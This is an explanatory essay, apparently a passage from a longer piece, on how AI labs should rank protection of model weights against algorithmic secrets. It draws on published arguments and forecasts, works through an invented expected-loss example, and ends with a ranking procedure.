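Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that weights are also easier to protect than algorithmic secrets. He expects most algorithmic secrets to be too costly to protect because they spread so easily in conversation. Almost nobody who uses a model, including most of the lab's own researchers, needs a copy of its weights. He compares weights to the private keys used in internet encryption, which companies routinely protect even though they would be worth billions to a thief.

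The comparison works best for a large model that the lab keeps in a few data centres. It is weaker once cloud partners and customers have copies, and it hardly applies to a small model that fits on a phone. Brundage also accepts that some secrets are worth protecting for a time, and that many models don't need extreme security. He wants labs to be able to protect the few that do.

### The case for secrets

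Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that protecting secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do little for China. But he argued that labs were already developing the methods behind much stronger models, and that a state that stole those methods in 2024 could still use them years later. He wanted labs to protect secrets "starting yesterday" and to begin preparing to protect weights, which he expected to take years.

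He estimated that the secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. Better methods gave about a threefold gain every year, so in his view the leaks helped Chinese labs as much as the export controls hurt them.

Aschenbrenner was more hopeful than Brundage about keeping secrets. He thought only dozens of people at a lab needed the key details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, where employees could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. But many of those firms can use non-compete agreements to stop departing employees from joining rivals for months, and labs in California cannot.

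Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that private methods would give American labs a lasting lead has not held up well. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades it "wrong" because the best open models were only three to six months behind. Algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled every eight months, and at that rate a six-month lead in methods is worth about 1.7 times as much compute, far below the 10 to 100 times he expected. The scorecard concludes that locking down weights and methods delays others but does not keep the ability from them for long.

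That does not cleanly test his argument, because he predicted a large lead only if labs kept their secrets. He would have expected a small gap if the secrets leaked. A reader of the scorecard also replied that open models were still too far behind to make the race less urgent.

Aschenbrenner's own reasoning implies that weights should come first once models can do AI research. He most feared the theft of a model that could replace human AI researchers, because a state that was far behind could use it to catch up. AI already does part of the research at Anthropic, so his case for protecting secrets before weights is weaker now than it was in 2024.

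### A shared baseline with separate targets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not choose between weights and secrets. Basic measures such as multifactor authentication and disk encryption protect both, so the first insight level adds only a few measures. The experts they consulted largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should contain. Above that baseline, a lab can set separate targets for weights and insights, as in RAND's example of weight level 4 with insight level 2. That combination disrupts few employees, because weight level 4 mostly changes servers and data centres that few of them work on directly.

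Protecting insights well but weights poorly makes less sense than the reverse, because anyone who takes the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. RAND therefore advises labs to protect the weights adequately before adding measures for insights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, uses a similar layout. It puts research, software and models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights sit in stricter enclaves that run only tested and approved code, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Its building rules depend on whether the lab is mainly worried about theft of weights or also about theft of methods.

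*Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that even a lab that can't stop the most capable states gains something from moving up a level. But the lab can't use the baseline approach to decide what to buy next, because RAND doesn't rank the measures within a level.

The order also depends on whether the lab ranks measures by importance or by value for money. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked projects for the whole field both ways. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. A shared library of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness, and neither of the other two projects made the top six.

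### The AI 2027 security forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), scores the protection of weights and secrets separately. To reach a given security level for weights, a lab must have a 95% chance of stopping the attacker matched to that level from taking them within two months. To reach it for secrets, the lab must have a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the most useful 10 kilobytes from the past month.

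Dean expected secrets to be much harder to defend. He estimated that a thief would have to move about a millionth as much data, though his own figures of 2 TB and 1 kilobyte differ by a factor of two billion. He also estimated that about 2,000 employees of the leading American company would have access to recent secrets during 2026. He assumed that 1% of them, or 20 people, would be leaking to China at that year's peak.

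In the forecast, the leading American company improves its weight security during 2026, but China still steals its best model in early 2027. With government help, the company reaches the highest security level for weights around the end of that year. It reaches that level for secrets only in 2028, after AI has taken over enough of the research that the company can cut the number of people with access to about 100. Weights come first because the company can protect them by restricting data-centre connections while its researchers keep working.

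Two replies in 2026 compared the scenario with events. One, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. It also found that the top American labs were at most two months apart, rather than the predicted three to nine. The review did not grade the security forecast. But if the labs are that close, a method taken from one to another would help less than the scenario implied, though it could still help a company further behind.

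The other reply supports protecting weights more strongly. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who worked on the scenario's timeline, noted that AI hacking had developed much as predicted. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations after the model found thousands of serious software flaws. The head of the Anthropic team that tested it estimated that competitors could match it within 6 to 18 months. Until then, a thief with the weights would have had a capability that most people could neither buy nor download.

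FutureSearch also noted that China's part in the scenario was so far absent or unknown. This is only weak evidence against the theft forecast, because a state would try to hide a successful theft and the scenario places the main theft in early 2027.

### An invented example

A lab can compare different thefts by estimating what each costs in an average year:

expected yearly loss = attempts a year × chance of success × loss per theft

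Suppose that 200 people leave a lab every year. All figures in this example are invented. Four leavers a year try to take files and code, and once every 25 years, one tries to take the weights of a large model, which the lab already keeps on central servers. The lab can spend the same extra amount on protecting either the files and code or the weights.

| | Files and code | Centrally stored weights |
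|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 4 | 0.04 |
| Chance of success | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Loss per theft | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $64 million | $8 million |
| Chance of success after the extra spending | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Expected yearly loss after the extra spending | $40 million | $1.6 million |
| Yearly saving | $24 million | $6.4 million |

Files and code come first, although one theft of weights would cost a hundred times as much as one theft of files. If extra protection costs less than $6.4 million a year for each asset, it is worth buying for both, and the order matters only if the lab can't protect them at the same time.

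The lab should compare savings rather than expected losses. Suppose 20 leavers a year also try to use remembered secrets in their next job, 90% of them succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $90 million, the largest of the three. But if better exit interviews cut the chance of success only to 85%, they save just $5 million, so remembered secrets would come last if the lab spent the same amount on each measure.

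The order can also change as the lab spends more. If a second round of spending on files cut the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.45, it would save $4 million, and the lab should protect the weights next.

### What reverses the order

The next table shows how far each figure would have to change, with the others held constant, before weights came first.

| Figure | In the example | Weights come first if it is |
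|---|---|---|
| Loss per theft of weights | $2 billion | Above $7.5 billion |
| Attempts on weights a year | 0.04 | Above 0.15 |
| Loss per theft of files | $20 million | Below $5.3 million |
| Chance of taking files after the extra spending | 0.5 | Above 0.72 |

The loss from weight theft could easily exceed $7.5 billion if it includes harm to the public. A criminal group might use the model to attack hospitals or power companies, or a state might use it to speed up its own AI research. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) treated weight theft as a strategic and geopolitical risk, not only as a problem for the company.

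The attempt rate is also uncertain. A rate of 0.15 a year means about one attempt every seven years. To rule out that rate by the usual 5% standard, a lab would need about 20 years without an attempt, and it would have to be sure that it would have noticed any attempt. No frontier lab has had valuable language models for nearly that long.

The controls already in place matter just as much. If the lab did not keep its weights on central servers, a leaver might have an 80% chance of taking them, and the expected loss would be $64 million, both the same as for files. If the extra spending paid for central storage and cut the chance to 10%, it would save $56 million a year, more than twice as much as the controls on files. Files come first in the original example only because the lab already keeps its weights on central servers.

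### Who bears the loss

The lab bears most of the loss when an engineer takes a training recipe to a rival. The rival gains much of what the lab loses, and customers may even get a better product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the wider effect of spreading such methods "highly contested", though some methods could make dangerous abilities easier to build.

A government might therefore count only part of the lab's loss, such as companies' reduced willingness to pay for research. If it counted $5 million of the $20 million lost in each file theft, the file controls in the example would save $6 million a year. Weights would then come first even at the original $2 billion.

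Much of the harm from stolen weights may fall on people with no connection to the lab. Suppose the $2 billion is the lab's own loss and the public would lose another $6 billion. Protecting the weights would then save $25.6 million a year in total, more than protecting the files, but only $6.4 million of that would go to the lab. The lab would therefore protect the weights before the files only if it counted the public's losses as well as its own.

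The lab might not even bear its own share. Brundage points out that if the public never learns of a theft, it can harm users and national security at no cost to the company. A small company's owners also can't lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $3 billion, their loss can't reach the $7.5 billion that would make weights the first priority, however much the theft harms others.

Competition also discourages labs from improving security. Aschenbrenner argues that a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security may fall behind its rivals, even though the country would gain if every lab did the same. He assumes an extreme case, in which American labs would otherwise lose their whole lead to theft, but the incentive exists in milder cases too, and a lab can't remove it alone. Governments could set a minimum standard for every lab or, as Brundage suggests, help pay for security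 tools that all labs can use.

### Rare and extreme losses

Expected loss works well for car insurance because companies can learn from thousands of accidents a year. In the example, someone succeeds in taking the weights only about once every 250 years, so the lab can't learn from experience whether that estimate is right. A control that works will also look the same from year to year as one that does nothing.

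An average can also depend largely on the worst outcomes. Suppose that 90% of weight thefts would cost $500 million and the other 10% $15.5 billion. The average is $2 billion, as in the example. If the worst thefts would instead cost $100 billion, the average rises to about $10.5 billion and weights come first. No past case can show which figure for the worst thefts is right.

Even when calculated correctly, the average loss can be the same for a certain loss of $8 million a year and a small chance of losing $2 billion. A company with large reserves might treat the two as equal, but one that would go bankrupt after a single theft should pay extra to avoid the larger loss. The public should also pay extra to avoid harm that would be permanent.

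A lab could instead set a maximum acceptable chance of the worst thefts. The lab in the example might decide that the chance of losing its weights must be below one in 1,000 a year. The chance is now one in 250, and the extra spending would reduce it to one in 1,250. The lab would therefore protect the weights first, although protecting files saves more on average.

Such a limit still relies on a probability that nobody can measure well. A lab using RAND's levels avoids this by choosing which attackers it wants to withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to quantify the losses from particular thefts, and describe their approach as qualitative. But a lab with a fixed budget still has to judge whether moving up a level is worth the money, so it can use levels for its worst risks and expected loss for the rest.

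One exceptional method could be worth as much as a model, and an average of $20 million for files would hide that value, so the lab should rank such a method separately from its ordinary code. If theft of the method would cost the lab $2 billion, and departing engineers try to take it once every 25 years and succeed 80% of the time, the expected loss is $64 million a year.

### A procedure for ranking

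A lab could set its own order in eight steps:

1. Bring every asset up to the baseline. This includes keeping weights on central servers, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, keeping access logs for several years and following a set procedure when people leave.
2. List the assets separately. Exceptional methods, small specialised models and copies held by partners each need their own entry, because they have different risks from ordinary code or the main copy of a large model.
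3. Set a minimum level for any asset whose theft could seriously harm the public, and pay for that level first. For most labs, this will mean the weights of their most dangerous models and perhaps a few methods.
4. Estimate attempts, chances of success and losses for every other asset. Use a low and a high figure for each, and record the lab's losses separately from the public's.
5. Estimate what each possible control would cost, including slower research, and rank the controls by the loss they prevent for each dollar. A control that protects several assets gets credit for all of them.
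6. Check whether the order survives the high and low estimates. If attempts on files in the example could be anywhere from two to eight a year, the saving is between $12 million and $48 million. If attempts on weights could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, the saving is between $1.6 million and $32 million. These ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain, and the lab could start with a control that helps with both, such as ending access to sensitive systems on the day someone resigns.
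7. Start early on anything that takes years. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That requires planning buildings and working with chip companies long before the lab needs the protection.
8. Spend part of the budget, then estimate the savings again before spending the rest.

Step 4 is the hardest, but a lab can improve its estimates by paying testers to try to take dummy files and dummy weights. These tests are much better at exposing weak controls than at proving that strong ones work. Ten failed attempts would not rule out a success rate of 25%, and the lab would need about 150 failures in a row to be confident that the rate was below 2%.

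### Signs that the order should change

The lab should repeat the ranking every few months and whenever something important changes. Model weights should rank higher when a new model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can, especially if the lab has decided not to release that model. They should also rank higher when a model starts to do much of the lab's research, and the lab may need to protect its methods more strongly soon afterwards.

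A new cloud partner, a customer with its own copy or a research team with direct access can also move weights up the list, even if the model has not changed. Before each new arrangement begins, the lab should check how many accounts can read the weights. If it can later remove most of that access, the weights may move back down.

A lab should move files and methods up the order when several people leave for the same rival, when it finds previously unnoticed copying in old logs, or when it makes a discovery that few outsiders could reproduce. If a government warns that a foreign state is recruiting the lab's staff, the lab has reason to review both weights and methods, since a state could use either.

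The lab should move a method down the order of protection when it publishes the method or a rival finds something better, and it should move a model's weights down when a free model matches that model's most valuable abilities. It can then relax the controls that slow its researchers most and spend the money saved on protecting newer secrets.
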